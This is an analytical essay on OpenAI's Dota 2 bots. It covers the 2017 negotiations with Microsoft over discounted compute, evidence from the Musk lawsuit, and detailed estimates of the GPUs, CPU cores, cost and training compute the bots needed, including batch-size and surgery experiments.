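Their main complaint was that Microsoft got nothing in return for the low price. Nadella wrote that Microsoft was just renting out hardware at a discount and learning nothing from OpenAI that it could use in its own work. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". He also saw little marketing benefit so far. Musk was partly responsible for that, because he had objected to the promotional duties in the 2016 deal until Microsoft removed them. Nadella has since testified that Microsoft gave the early discount expecting promotional advantages (Quartz, 2026).

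The executives also doubted that OpenAI was close to anything important. Nadella had heard that Musk was telling everyone about an imminent breakthrough in AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks). He took this fairly seriously and thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than any of Microsoft's own teams or customers. Scott was "highly skeptical". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough. But his visit was weak evidence about Dota, because the project's first reinforcement-learning results came in March 2017, probably after his visit.

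Some people at Microsoft disliked the idea of machines beating humans. Zander had written in August that Microsoft's publicity staff believed Nadella opposed it, although Zander thought they were taking him too literally. Eric Horvitz, a leading Microsoft researcher, suspected that the Dota work was meant to show how AI can "crush humans", to support Musk's warnings about AI. He had suggested to Brockman that they work together on AI that extends human abilities, but had sensed little interest. Shum thought Altman wanted to beat human champions because DeepMind had done so.

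If either man was right about the motive, it could help explain the size of the request. A laboratory needs more machines to beat the world champions in public than to find out whether a method works. It can stop testing a method once the bot is clearly improving, but to beat the champions it has to keep training until the bot wins, preferably by the next tournament.

Microsoft also had good reasons to agree. Zander expected that publicity from Altman and Musk would help Azure, and that such a large job would force Microsoft to prepare its machines for work at that scale and let it order hardware in larger quantities. The executives also worried about Amazon. Tanzer had noticed that OpenAI's people had recently been "across the lake", where Amazon has its headquarters. Scott thought they might leave angrily and disparage Azure at a time when they were recruiting well and gaining influence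 in the field. In one email, which PC Gamer attributes to Zander and Sherwood News to Horvitz, the worst case was that OpenAI would do all this and then produce a big innovation and share it with a competitor. Zander argued that Microsoft should walk away only if it was convinced that OpenAI would never produce anything of unique value to its cloud partner.

In the published extracts, people at Microsoft argue about what the company would gain by paying for $300 million of compute for a Dota bot, but nobody asks whether the bot needs that much. We can therefore infer very little from their refusal about whether Altman's number was too high.

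### Did Nadella agree?

According to GeekWire, Microsoft ultimately passed on the Dota deal. But Musk's lawyers told the court in their proposed findings of fact (quoted in PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*) that Musk called Nadella in 2017 to ask for more discounted compute for Dota, and "Nadella agreed".

These are probably two different requests. The lawyers describe a call from Musk about a bot that would try to defeat a human champion, which fits the conversation in June and the 1v1 match in August. Zander turned down Altman's later proposal for 5v5. Microsoft could easily have helped with the first request and refused the second.

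It is less clear what Nadella agreed to in June. He is very unlikely to have agreed to 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs, since the 1v1 bot that played in August used 256 K80s, the chip named in the 2016 term sheet. After the call, Musk emailed that Nadella had promised only to talk to his team. When Tanzer reviewed the history in August, the discount he described was the one from 2016.

The simplest explanation is that Microsoft let OpenAI use its three-year allowance faster than planned, perhaps with some extra capacity. That would account for both Musk's thanks in August and Tanzer's complaint that the allowance would last only half as long as intended. Musk's lawyers had an obvious reason to describe even a modest favour as agreement to the request, because it showed Musk obtaining valuable help for OpenAI.

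PC Gamer attributes the 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores of OpenAI Five to OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft. But according to OpenAI's June 2018 announcement of that system, they ran on Google's cloud, and only the 1v1 bot ran on Azure.

### How far the emails show a technical need

The exhibits GeekWire read were a partial record that Musk's side had selected to support its claims. The trial brought out more documents, but it was a poor test of how much compute Dota needed, because none of the parties had a reason to argue that it needed less. Musk's case was stronger if the compute he had helped obtain was valuable. OpenAI cited its need for compute to defend its change of structure. Microsoft's lawyer told The American Lawyer (2026) that Musk had abandoned OpenAI and left it "in need of massive amounts of compute and capital". The jury ruled against Musk because he had sued too late,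 according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Altman, like Sutskever when he wrote to Musk, was writing to the party he hoped would pay, which makes his emails less reliable evidence of what the bot required. A high opening figure also left him room to come down. Within about five months he went from $300 million to $35–50 million, although the 5v5 game had not become any easier. He may have padded the first figure, scaled back the plan or expected to find the rest of the money elsewhere.

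People also wrote different things to different readers. In January 2018, when Nadella was hearing that Musk thought OpenAI was close to a breakthrough, Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that it was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", according to The Verge.

The best evidence of real demand is Tanzer's remark that OpenAI would use up its allowance in half the time. Tanzer worked for the supplier, which could see OpenAI's usage, and he had no reason to flatter OpenAI. At that rate, OpenAI would use $60 million of compute in 18 months, or about $3.3 million a month at list price. The 600 GPUs that Sutskever counted in July 2017 would account for only about $0.5 million of that, even if OpenAI rented them all from Azure and ran them full-time. Much of the rest was probably for CPU cores running copies of the game, or for growth that Tanzer expected later.

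Still, paying a fifth of the normal price made it easier for OpenAI to use so many servers. It clearly had plenty of experiments to run, but we can't infer from its heavy use how well the bot would have done with fewer machines.

### The move to Google

By January 2018 Tanzer had told Altman that he was struggling to find anyone at Microsoft to sponsor a larger deal, and Altman began looking for alternatives. Microsoft's executives had worried about losing OpenAI to Amazon, but OpenAI signed with Google for the Dota project. GeekWire reported the deal but gave no price. The choice of Google was a little awkward because Altman had first proposed the laboratory to Musk in 2015 by arguing that someone other than Google should build advanced AI first.

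OpenAI rented the CPU cores from Google on a "preemptible" basis, which cost less because Google could take them back at short notice. This suited the work fairly well, because losing a few of many thousands of parallel games does little harm to training.

Microsoft's refusal delayed the project only briefly, if at all. On 23 April 2018 Zilis, who by then worked for OpenAI and kept Musk informed, passed on Altman's view that 5v5 looked better than expected. She added that the bot's rapid improvement had made some people at OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought.

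In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider, though not because of Dota. In an email to Nadella and Bill Gates that June, two months after OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" while OpenAI and DeepMind were competing over "the most impressive game-playing stunt", as Warren reported. He became interested when they turned to language models, and he feared that Microsoft was falling behind Google.

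## How the Dota 2 training systems used their machines

OpenAI trained its 5v5 bot on Google's cloud with a system called Rapid. Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor had built the first version to show what large-scale computing could do for reinforcement learning. Rapid divides the training loop among several pools of machines, whose sizes depend on different features of Dota.

### From a game to a new policy

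Berner and colleagues describe the final version of Rapid, which worked like this:

1. *CPU cores run the games.* Each machine runs many separate copies of Dota. On every fourth frame, a copy sends out an observation. It doesn't wait for the answer but plays four more frames in the meantime.
2. *Forward-pass GPUs choose the actions.* These GPUs run the policy without changing it. They handle observations in batches of about 60, draw an action for each and send it back to the game. Five copies of the network control the five heroes of a team. The copies have identical parameters, but each has its own memory of the game.
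3. *The games send in their results.* After 256 time steps, or 34 seconds of play, the machine running the game sends that stretch to an optimizer GPU, which stores it in a buffer.
4. *Optimizer GPUs adjust the policy.* Each one draws 120 samples of 16 time steps at random from its buffer and calculates a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters. The system averages the gradients of all the optimizer GPUs and applies the result everywhere at once. With 1,536 GPUs, one update averages over 2.9 million time steps.
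5. *A controller passes on the new policy.* After 32 updates, which take about a minute, the optimizers store a new version of the parameters in a central database. The forward-pass GPUs check it often and load the newest version.

Games continued as the policy changed, so a training game would begin under one version and end under another, dozens of versions later. Early in the project, the machines played whole games before sending in any data. By the time the data arrived, it could be several hours old, and the policy could have been updated thousands of times since. Gradients from such old data were often useless or harmful, so the team switched to sending data in half-minute pieces.

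The pools also had to grow together because OpenAI wanted the optimizers to use each piece of play about once. Adding only optimizer GPUs would have made them go over the same play repeatedly, while adding only CPU cores would have left much of the new play unused.

The figures in OpenAI's June 2018 post suggest that the games then produced observations about as fast as the optimizers used them. The optimizers used 1,048,576 observations per update and made about 60 updates per minute, or roughly 1.05 million observations per second. The games produced 7.5 observations per second of play for each team. At 180 years of play per day, that comes to about 990,000 observations per second for both teams.

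Another set of computers was dedicated to rating the bot. They downloaded the latest version, played 750 games between it and older bots of known strength, and logged a TrueSkill rating about every two hours.

### Two cores per game

The pool of CPU cores was by far the largest in number. Playing 180 years of Dota 2 per day at normal speed requires running 65,700 games at once (180 × 365). OpenAI had 128,000 cores, or about two per game.

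This assumes that every core ran games all day and that the games ran at normal speed. The second assumption is doubtful, because in the final system the team ran its games at about half speed, which let it fit slightly more than twice as many onto the same machines. If the June 2018 system did the same, it was running about 131,000 games with one core each. Either way, an hour of play used about two core-hours.

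Two cores per game at 30 frames per second is about 65 milliseconds of core time per frame, more than one might expect from game logic that takes "milliseconds" per frame. At one millisecond per frame, a single core could run a game at 33 times normal speed.

The neural network probably accounts for part of the difference. According to OpenAI's post, the machines that ran the games in June 2018 also ran the bot, and the post lists no GPUs for running it. Reading the state of the game also took time. The team first read it through Dota's scripting language, which was rather slow, and Valve later helped add a faster method.

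The 1v1 bot needed much less computing power per game. It played 300 years of Dota 2 per day, which is equivalent to running 109,500 games at once at normal speed. It had 60,000 cores, so each core handled the equivalent of nearly two games at a time.

### What drove the GPU count

A full game has about 20,000 time steps and ten heroes, so the GPUs had to run about 200,000 forward passes through the network. Acting on every frame would have quadrupled that number.

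The amount of arithmetic in each pass depends on the size of the network, and hidden information affects that size. Unlike a chess program, which can see the whole board, a Dota bot has to remember where it last saw an enemy and what that enemy was carrying. OpenAI therefore used an LSTM, a type of network layer that carries a memory from one time step to the next. In the final version, this layer held 84% of the network's 159 million parameters.

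The roughly 16,000 values in each observation put more strain on memory and the connections between machines than on arithmetic. In June 2018 an observation was 36.8 kilobytes. At 180 years of play per day, sending just one team's observations from each game would require about 18 gigabytes per second. Each optimizer GPU processed 120 samples at a time, the most its memory could hold, so OpenAI had to add GPUs to average over more play at each update.

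The lack of human data affected every pool of machines, because OpenAI Five had to produce all its own examples, including those of very bad play. The one exception was that the items heroes bought in training drew on what people usually buy. The 5.8 million expert games that OpenAI had downloaded by August 2017 contain about 500 years of play. OpenAI Five played that much in under three days, and by April 2019 it had played about 45,000 years, according to OpenAI's post on the match against OG.

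We can use these figures to estimate how much computing one 45-minute training game took by the end. The final run averaged 250 years of play per day on 80,000 to 172,800 cores, which comes to 40 to 85 minutes of CPU core time per game. Training the 159-million-parameter network on all ten heroes' decisions takes about 1.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations, or roughly a minute on a GPU that delivers 3.3 teraflop/s (trillion operations per second). Choosing the actions takes a third as many operations. The game therefore needed far more CPU time than GPU time, but a CPU core is much cheaper to rent than a GPU.

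### Numbers instead of pixels

OpenAI Five received the game state as lists of numbers instead of screen images, which avoided a large amount of computation. The data came from Dota's programming interface for bots, which supplies the positions, health and other properties of everything a team can see.

If the bot had learned from images, every training game would have had to render them, which would have defeated the workaround OpenAI described in August 2017 for running Dota without a GPU. In 2018, when it was training on 256 GPUs, OpenAI estimated that rendering alone would take thousands. The network would also have needed more computation to learn to interpret the images. Berner and colleagues write that using pixels would have increased the project's computing needs "many-fold", and that they wanted to study planning rather than vision.

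Reading numbers gave the bot an advantage because it saw everything available to its team at once, while people have to click on a unit to see some of its details. Whether that made the matches unfair is debatable. OpenAI's hardware figures apply to a bot that reads the game's data. A bot that played from the screen, as people do, would have needed much more hardware.

### How the hardware grew

The 2018 post describes the hardware for the 1v1 bot and the early 5v5 system, and Berner and colleagues describe it for the final run.

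| | 1v1 bot, August 2017 | OpenAI Five, 6 June 2018 | Final run, June 2018 to April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | 60,000 | 128,000 | 80,000–172,800 |
| Optimizer GPUs | 256 (K80) | 256 (P100) | 480–1,536 |
| Forward-pass GPUs | – | – | 500–1,440 |
| Play per day | about 300 years | about 180 years | about 250 years on average |
| Observations or time steps per update | 8.4 million | 1.0 million | 1.0–3.1 million |
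| Updates per minute | about 20 | about 60 | about 30 |
| Parameters in the network | – | about 15 million | 43 million, later 159 million |
| Compute to adjust the policy | – | – | 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days |

(OpenAI gave the size of the June 2018 network as 58 megabytes, which is about 15 million parameters at four bytes each.)

The number of cores roughly doubled and then stayed in the same range, while the number of GPUs rose from 256 to nearly 3,000, if both pools peaked at the same time. Most of this difference came from the network, which grew more than tenfold between June and the end of August 2018. A larger network needs more computation to make each decision and to learn from it, but running the game takes the same amount.

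This also explains why, by OpenAI's figures, OpenAI Five's training compute grew faster than its total play between its defeats at The International in August 2018 and its win over OG the following April. Compute grew eightfold, while total play grew 4.5 times, from 10,000 to 45,000 years. On 26 August, three days after the second defeat, the team doubled the width of the LSTM, which more than tripled the number of parameters.

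### What the 770 petaflop/s-days include

Berner and colleagues calculated the total from the training program. They used a profiling tool to count the operations in one update on one GPU, then multiplied that count by the number of GPUs and updates. They did this for each period between major changes and added up the results. The margin of 50 comes mostly from uncertainty about what to count, such as operations that only log the bot's progress, and from using a simplified history that leaves out some crashes and restarts.

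The total covers training up to the match against OG on 13 April 2019. It had reached 820 petaflop/s-days by the time OpenAI switched the bot off on 22 April. OpenAI's post that month gives a rounder figure of 800 petaflop/s-days for the same run.

The amount of play allows a rough check of OpenAI's figure of 800 petaflop/s-days. The check assumes that each hero's decision goes into training once and takes six operations per parameter, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. It also assumes that the first 10,000 years of play used the 43-million-parameter network and the other 35,000 years used the large one. Leaving out the moves of old versions that served as opponents, the total is about 880 petaflop/s-days. This is about 10% above OpenAI's figure, which is closer than such simple assumptions would be expected to get.

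The optimizer GPUs, the only machines counted in the 770, accounted for about 30% of the cost of training. The forward-pass GPUs and the CPU cores that ran the games accounted for another 30% each, and everything else, including the controller and the rating machines, accounted for 10%.

There were about as many forward-pass GPUs as optimizers, but they did much less arithmetic. A forward pass takes a third of the operations of a full training step, so these GPUs added roughly 250 to 300 petaflop/s-days, which puts their utilisation at around a third of the optimizers'. The optimizers could process 1,920 time steps at once from finished play, while the forward-pass GPUs had to process observations from running games about 60 at a time.

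The 770 figure is still reasonable to use for comparing training runs, since other laboratories' totals usually leave out the same things. It is a much poorer guide to how many machines OpenAI had to rent.

### The same run in 180 days or in ten

OpenAI Five used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute over 180 days of training, an average of 4.3 petaflop/s. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a version of its 2018 compute analysis, assumes 33% utilisation. At that utilisation, a GPU rated at 10 teraflop/s, about Nvidia's rating for the P100, delivers 3.3 teraflop/s, so the run would need about 1,300 optimizer GPUs. To finish in ten days, the upper end of Sutskever's range for a useful experiment, it would need about 23,000.

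The estimate of 1,300 GPUs is within the actual range of 480 to 1,536 but near the top, so the GPUs probably achieved somewhat more than 33% utilization. Rerun, a second training run in 2019, used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute on 512 optimizer GPUs over about two months, or about 5 teraflop/s per GPU. At that speed, the two estimates fall to about 860 and 15,000.

Both calculations also assume that the work splits perfectly among any number of GPUs, which is reasonable for 1,300 but not for 23,000. By early April 2019, OpenAI Five had gone through about 220,000 versions of 32 updates each, or about seven million updates. Over 180 days, that is about one update every two seconds. Doing them in ten days would leave about an eighth of a second for each, including the time to average the gradients from 23,000 GPUs. OpenAI could have made fewer updates and averaged each over more play, but beyond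 some point more play barely improves an update.

The other pools would also have had to grow. A ten-day run would have needed over two million CPU cores and about 46,000 GPUs, counting the forward-pass pool at the same size.

### Requested and used

The final run used up to 2,976 GPUs of both kinds, about 60% of the 5,000 that Sutskever had wanted for the whole laboratory. In hindsight his request looks reasonable, though early. Musk's 10,000 servers would have held at least three times as many GPUs as the run used, and 27 times as many with eight per server.

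The gap is much smaller when counted in servers. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018) lists two types of Azure machine in its largest cluster at the time, one with 20 CPU cores and no GPU, the other with 24 cores and four GPUs. At 20 cores per machine, 172,800 cores fill 8,640 servers, and several hundred more for the GPUs bring the final run to about 9,000. With 96 cores per machine, the total would have been closer to 2,000.

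Ten thousand servers is therefore a plausible number for running Dota games, but most of them would not have needed a GPU. Ten thousand machines of the second type would have had 240,000 cores, somewhat more than OpenAI Five ever used, and 40,000 GPUs, of which about 37,000 would have been idle. Someone at OpenAI may have estimated how many machines the games would take and Musk may have added the GPUs, but there is no direct evidence of this.

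OpenAI also probably couldn't have run 10,000 servers in 2017. Its cluster used Kubernetes, a program that assigns jobs to machines, and it kept breaking as it grew. After 500 machines, researchers' commands began to time out. Some time after 1,000, a database filled up, every machine failed its health check, and the software that adjusts the cluster's size marked all the workers for shutdown. Copying the 17-gigabyte Dota game to a new machine often took 30 minutes and held up every other program waiting to start there. In January 2018 the cluster had just over 2,500 machines, and the newest version of Kubernetes officially supported 5,000. This wasn't a hard limit, because OpenAI ran its largest jobs without Kubernetes, but making 10,000 servers usable would have taken a lot of engineering.

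If the final run used an average of 126,000 cores and 2,000 GPUs, roughly the middle of each range, its cost can be estimated from Azure's 2016 list price of $1.15 per GPU-hour and an assumed five cents per core-hour. At those prices, 180 days would cost about $37 million, or about $40 million with the overhead. This is far less than the $300 million Altman had asked Microsoft for, but his later proposal, for $35–50 million in credits, would have roughly covered this one run. The estimate is crude because P100s cost more than the K80s that the $1.15 price was for, and OpenAI's preemptible cores cost less than ordinary ones. It also excludes every other experiment.

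Several things could explain why OpenAI asked for so much more than it used.

The most important factor is probably the length of the run. In 2017 the Dota team was used to experiments of up to two weeks. Finishing the final run in ten days would have taken 46,000 GPUs, enough to fill 10,000 servers with four or five GPUs each, which is almost exactly what Musk requested. The match must be partly luck, because nobody in June 2017 knew that the job would take 770 petaflop/s-days. But anyone who expected a very large job and a short deadline would have estimated a very large number of machines. OpenAI cut the number by a factor of 18 by stretching the run to 180 days.

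OpenAI also expected to run many experiments at once. Brockman told Y Combinator that the Dota team had about ten people and tried new ideas every week. Parallel experiments matter less for the later period. OpenAI wrote in April 2019 that after The International it was already spending the vast majority of the project's compute on a single model, and could scale up further only by training for longer.

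Altman's figure was partly a bargaining position, since he lowered it by more than 80% within months. Bargaining is a weaker explanation for Sutskever's request, which was fairly close to what OpenAI eventually used.

Finally, nobody knew what 5v5 would require. OpenAI thought it might need new algorithms, and even in June 2018, when its bot could beat amateurs, it warned that the bot might not succeed against professionals that August. Some of the bot's weakness came from bugs, including one that gave a hero a large penalty for reaching level 25. Fixing these bugs improved training without any extra machines. In 2017 the team could not have known how much of the remaining progress would come from more hardware and how much from such fixes. Because the possible needs ranged so widely, it made sense to ask for an amount near the top of the range, particularly since somebody else might pay.

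The hardware OpenAI used is also an imprecise measure of what it needed. According to Berner and colleagues, the size of each update changed many times as the available compute rose or fell. OpenAI also lacked the machines to test new training settings in separate experiments, so it tried them on OpenAI Five itself, during the run meant to beat the world champions, and undid the ones that failed.

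## Experiments on what more machines bought

Berner and colleagues at OpenAI could not feasibly repeat the ten-month training of OpenAI Five with different numbers of machines, so they experimented with smaller training runs. The baseline run used 64 optimizer GPUs, 64 forward-pass GPUs and 6,400 CPU cores, an eighth of what OpenAI later used for Rerun, its second full training run. They changed one setting at a time and trained each variant for about a week.

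The experiments measured speed by counting how many versions of the policy a run went through before it first reached a given TrueSkill rating. A variant that needed half as many versions as the standard copy had a speed-up of two. The milestones were ratings of 100, 125, 150 and 175. Random play has a rating of 0, a simple hand-written bot about 105, and the version that beat OG 254, so the experiments cover only the easier part of the progress to that level.

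### Eight times the machines

The team increased the batch size by expanding all three pools of machines in the same proportion. Going from 123,000 to 983,000 time steps per update required eight times as many machines and made training about 2.5 times faster.

A training run that took ten days on the small set of machines would therefore take four on the large one. Ten days on 64 optimizer GPUs is 640 GPU-days, and four days on 512 is 2,048, so OpenAI would have the same bot six days sooner but use 3.2 times as much GPU time. Each doubling of the machines made training about 36% faster, while a perfect split of the work would have made it 100% faster.

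The speed-up of 2.5 is for a rating of 175. It was smaller at lower ratings, and Berner and colleagues suspect that it keeps growing as the bot improves. They also used the same learning rate (the step size at each update) for every batch size. Larger batches usually work best with a different rate, so the large batch may have done worse than it could have. The team mostly ran each variant once. Four identical runs of the standard copy differed by about 2 rating points, which is too little to explain a speed-up of 2.5 but enough to hide small differences.

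Rerun used the larger batch and reached superhuman play in two months. Berner and colleagues would have expected the smaller batch to take five months, and probably longer. If the speed-up later in training were a factor of eight, it would take 16 months. A team with 128 GPUs and 6,400 cores might therefore have reached the same level in five to 16 months. This is an extrapolation from one week of training, but it suggests that OpenAI's hardware mostly reduced training time.

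### Fresh games

Two other experiments explain why the project needed so many CPU cores running at once.

One experiment tested how training on older data affected learning. The team defined staleness as the number of versions the policy had advanced since playing a given stretch of game. They increased it by holding finished play in a queue before passing it to the optimizers. Data about eight versions old slowed learning markedly, although eight versions is only several minutes of training. The team had expected such short delays to matter little, because each update changed the policy only slightly. They aimed for a staleness between zero and one in their final system.

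The other experiment tested the effect of reusing data. The team kept the same optimizers but cut the number of machines producing games to a half, a quarter and an eighth, so the optimizers drew each sample more often. Using samples two or three times could halve the speed of learning. The run with an eighth of the machines, where the measured reuse was 6.3, seems to have stalled below a rating of 75, worse than the hand-written bot. Some of the harm may have come from less varied data, since fewer machines also meant fewer games running at once.

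Together these results rule out the obvious ways to save on cores. A team can't collect games for a month on a few machines and train on them afterwards, because the games would be thousands of versions old. Halving the number of machines that play doesn't save money either. Those machines and their GPUs made up about 60% of the running cost of OpenAI Five, so halving them cuts the hourly cost to 70%. If training then takes twice as long, the total cost is 140% of the original.

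Using only fresh data also slowed training. In one test, the optimizers used only data from the current version of the agent and used each sample at most once, so they had to wait for new games. This run learned about as much per update as the ordinary one but took nearly three times as long to reach a rating of 150.

### When a larger batch stops helping

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) presents a theory of how far extra machines can speed up training. The Dota team supplied the measurements on its bots.

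Each update follows a gradient averaged over a batch. A single sample's gradient is partly information and partly accident, since a hero may die because of a bad move or because the opponent happened to be nearby. Averaging cancels the accidents. Once they have mostly cancelled, more samples add almost nothing. The gradient noise scale estimates where this happens:

$$B_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

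Here *G* is the true gradient, the average over all possible samples, and |*G*|² is its squared length. The numerator, tr(Σ), is the total variance of the individual samples' gradients around it. (The exact version also takes into account how sharply the error curves in each direction, which is expensive to compute.) The result is a number of samples. A batch of size *B* achieves this fraction of the greatest progress that one update could make:

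$$\frac{1}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}$$

With a noise scale of 1,000, each update makes 9% of the possible progress with a batch of 100, 50% with a batch of 1,000, and 91% with a batch of 10,000. The first tenfold increase in machines therefore makes each update 5.5 times as useful, and the second makes it only 1.8 times as useful.

Over a whole training run, the theory leads to a trade-off between the number of updates *S*, which sets the time, and the number of samples *E*, which sets the cost:

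$$\frac{S}{S_{\min}} = 1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B} \qquad\qquad \frac{E}{E_{\min}} = 1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}$$

The critical batch size, *B*<sub>crit</sub>, should be close to the noise scale averaged over the run. Training at that size takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of samples.

McCandlish and colleagues checked this by training image classifiers, language models and game bots at many batch sizes. The critical batch size was about 15,000 for the ImageNet photographs, between 400 and 8,000 for Atari games, and about 3 million for 1v1 Dota. The noise scale usually predicted it to within a factor of ten. For 1v1 Dota it predicted 300,000, about a tenth of the measured value.

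OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), a plain-language account of the same research, explains why hard tasks tolerate large batches. A network first learns obvious and common patterns, which it can pick up from a few samples. Later it learns rarer and subtler ones, so it can use many more samples in each batch before they become repetitive. The noise scale therefore tends to grow tenfold or more during training.

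The 1v1 bot of 2017 used a batch of 8.4 million observations. With a critical batch of 3 million, the trade-off implies that training took 1.36 times the minimum number of updates and 3.8 times the minimum number of samples. A batch of 3 million would have taken twice the minimum of each. On these figures, OpenAI used almost twice as much play as it would have at the critical size to finish about a third sooner. The waste was far greater early in training, when the critical batch was only about 50,000.

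For 5v5, McCandlish and colleagues report a noise scale of 100,000 early in training and 24 million averaged over the run. The same formula gives the speed-up to expect from the eightfold increase in machines that Berner and colleagues tested:

| Assumed critical batch | Predicted speed-up from eight times the machines |
|---|---|
| 100,000 (noise scale early in training) | 1.6 |
| 270,000 (the value that fits the experiment) | 2.5 |
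| 24 million (average noise scale) | 7.7 |

The measured 2.5 is therefore about what one would expect in the first week, and later in training the same machines may have come much closer to paying for themselves. (If the noise scale counts the five heroes' observations separately, 24 million is 4.8 million time steps, and the last speed-up is still 6.8.)

The 24 million figure is the weak point, because McCandlish and colleagues lacked the machines to measure the critical batch for 5v5. Their estimate of "more than 8 million" is simply the batch that the Dota team was using, and it is a lower bound only if the team had chosen well. The noise scale also broadly failed to match the critical batch that Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, measured directly on two of its OLMo language models. The critical batch rose quickly at first, as the theory would suggest, but then levelled off.

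### Easier and harder versions of the problem

How many machines a bot needs also depends on how its developers define the problem. Developers of Dota bots could choose what to reward, how far ahead the bot should look and how many heroes to include.

OpenAI rewarded one 1v1 bot only for winning or losing. It learned about ten times more slowly than the bot OpenAI compared it with, and stopped improving for a while in the middle of training. OpenAI didn't say whether the two bots had the same hardware. If the comparison was with the main 1v1 bot, having fewer machines could account for all of the difference in speed. The win-or-loss bot had 4,500 cores and 16 K80 GPUs, a thirteenth and a sixteenth of what the main bot had, so even training for ten times as long would have used fewer machine-hours.

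A later 5v5 test was better controlled because Berner and colleagues compared the bot with their standard version. Rewarded only for the result, the bot reached a rating of 155, far better than the hand-written bot, but needed much more play to get there. It was weak in the opening and better at coordinating fights near the end, perhaps because the reward came at the end of the game.

The time horizon is how far into the future rewards still count. The training program multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below one, for every time step that it lies ahead. The horizon is then

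$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

where *T* is the length of a time step, 0.133 seconds. A γ of 0.9993 gives about 180 seconds. The team took a skilled bot trained at that horizon and continued its training at several others. Longer horizons produced bots that won more often, up to the longest ones tested, which were between six and 12 minutes, although the gains shrank towards the end.

Researchers had generally expected horizons this long to require new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a program plans in large chunks and then fills in the details. The original PPO paper halved the weight of a reward for every half-second of delay. By June 2018, OpenAI Five was training with the same algorithm and a half-life of five minutes.

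Lengthening the horizon changes only one number in the settings, but it probably increases the need for machines indirectly. Each action gets credited with more of what happens later in the game, including much that it didn't cause, so the gradients become noisier. McCandlish and colleagues expected a larger noise scale for tasks with rare rewards or long horizons for this reason. OpenAI's use of frequent small rewards, and its practice of starting with a short horizon and lengthening it, were thus partly ways to manage with less hardware.

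Adding heroes slowed training surprisingly little. In early training, a bot learning 80 heroes progressed at about 0.8 times the speed of one learning 17. If that held for the whole run, training would take about a quarter longer. Limiting the game to 17 heroes made the matches less like real Dota, but lifting the limit would not have changed the order of magnitude of the hardware needed.

### Surgery and Rerun

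Surgery, OpenAI's method for transferring trained parameters to a changed game or network, had to produce a new network that played as well as the old one and could keep learning.

The simplest case is adding units to a layer. Suppose the layer computes *y* = *W*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>1</sub> and the next one computes *z* = *W*<sub>2</sub>*y* + *b*<sub>2</sub>. The team gave the new units random incoming weights, so that they would differ from one another, and set their outgoing weights in *W*<sub>2</sub> to zero, so that adding them didn't change *z*. As training continues, the zeros change wherever the new units are useful. The team added new observations in a similar way, by setting the weights on the new inputs to zero.

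This trick failed for the LSTM, the memory layer, because its output feeds back into itself. When the team doubled the LSTM's width in August 2018, they gave the new weights small random values, as large as possible without noticeably lowering the bot's rating.

The team had to introduce changes to the game itself more slowly. When it gave the bot control of "buyback" (paying gold to revive a dead hero immediately), which a hand-written rule had previously handled, the bot used it badly at first and began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback. After that, the team introduced new features in a small share of training games and gradually raised the share. It also froze learning for several hours after each operation while the training program's running averages adjusted.

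Many attempts at surgery failed. The tools could rarely remove anything from the network, so it also accumulated leftover parts. Someone discovered by accident that after setting 128 leftover parameters to zero, the bot won about 55% of games against its unaltered self.

To assess the savings and drawbacks of surgery, OpenAI trained a new bot, Rerun, from scratch, using the final network architecture and game version throughout. Rerun used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original's 770, and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when the team stopped training.

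The paper is inconsistent about how long this took. The main text gives the duration as "2 months" but the dates as 18 May to 12 June 2019, which is under four weeks. An appendix gives the end date as 12 July, which must be right because the training schedule includes a change of settings on day 42.

Finding the method therefore took at least five times as much compute as repeating it. The real ratio is higher, because the 770 covers only one run of a longer project and because Rerun ended up the stronger bot. OpenAI used the extra compute to learn what to do. For example, it worried that its heroes clumped together in one part of the map, so it assigned them to areas at random and penalised them for leaving. In a later test, this turned out to have helped very little.

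Repeating the training was not entirely straightforward either. When the team included every item from the start, one of them, the Divine Rapier, could make the bot's performance decline. A hero who dies drops the Rapier, and anybody can pick it up. The original bot had coped with the Rapier, but it first encountered the item late in training, after its heroes had learned to share rewards fully.

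Surgery seems to have been worthwhile. Restarting training after each of about twenty major changes would have taken 40 months at Rerun's pace and used about 3,000 petaflop/s-days of compute. Berner and colleagues admit that in practice they would have made fewer changes.

Rerun also used 1,024 GPUs of both kinds and 51,200 CPU cores at a time, far fewer machines than OpenAI had asked for. The 1v1 bot had more cores than that in August 2017. At the prices used earlier to estimate the original run's cost at $37 million, two months of Rerun would cost about $5 million. But nobody could have bought that run in 2017, because it depended on two years of finding out which network, rewards and settings worked.

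### Did twice the cores make the bot twice as good?

Brockman's account in court, in which the cores doubled every week and the bot got twice as good, can mean several things.

In the batch-size experiment, each doubling of every kind of machine made early 5v5 training about 1.36 times as fast. At least for that stage of training, this contradicts "twice as good" if the phrase means learning twice as fast.

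Doubling only the cores that play the games, with their GPUs, is closer to what Brockman described. The team tried this as part of the sample-reuse experiment. Doubling them in a balanced system brought a small but real improvement. The gain was much larger when the system started with too few cores. A bot trained with an eighth of the usual number stalled, while one with the full number learned normally. With only 16 cores, the first Dota bot was very likely short of fresh games, so doubling its cores could have helped dramatically for a while, which would fit what Brockman remembers.

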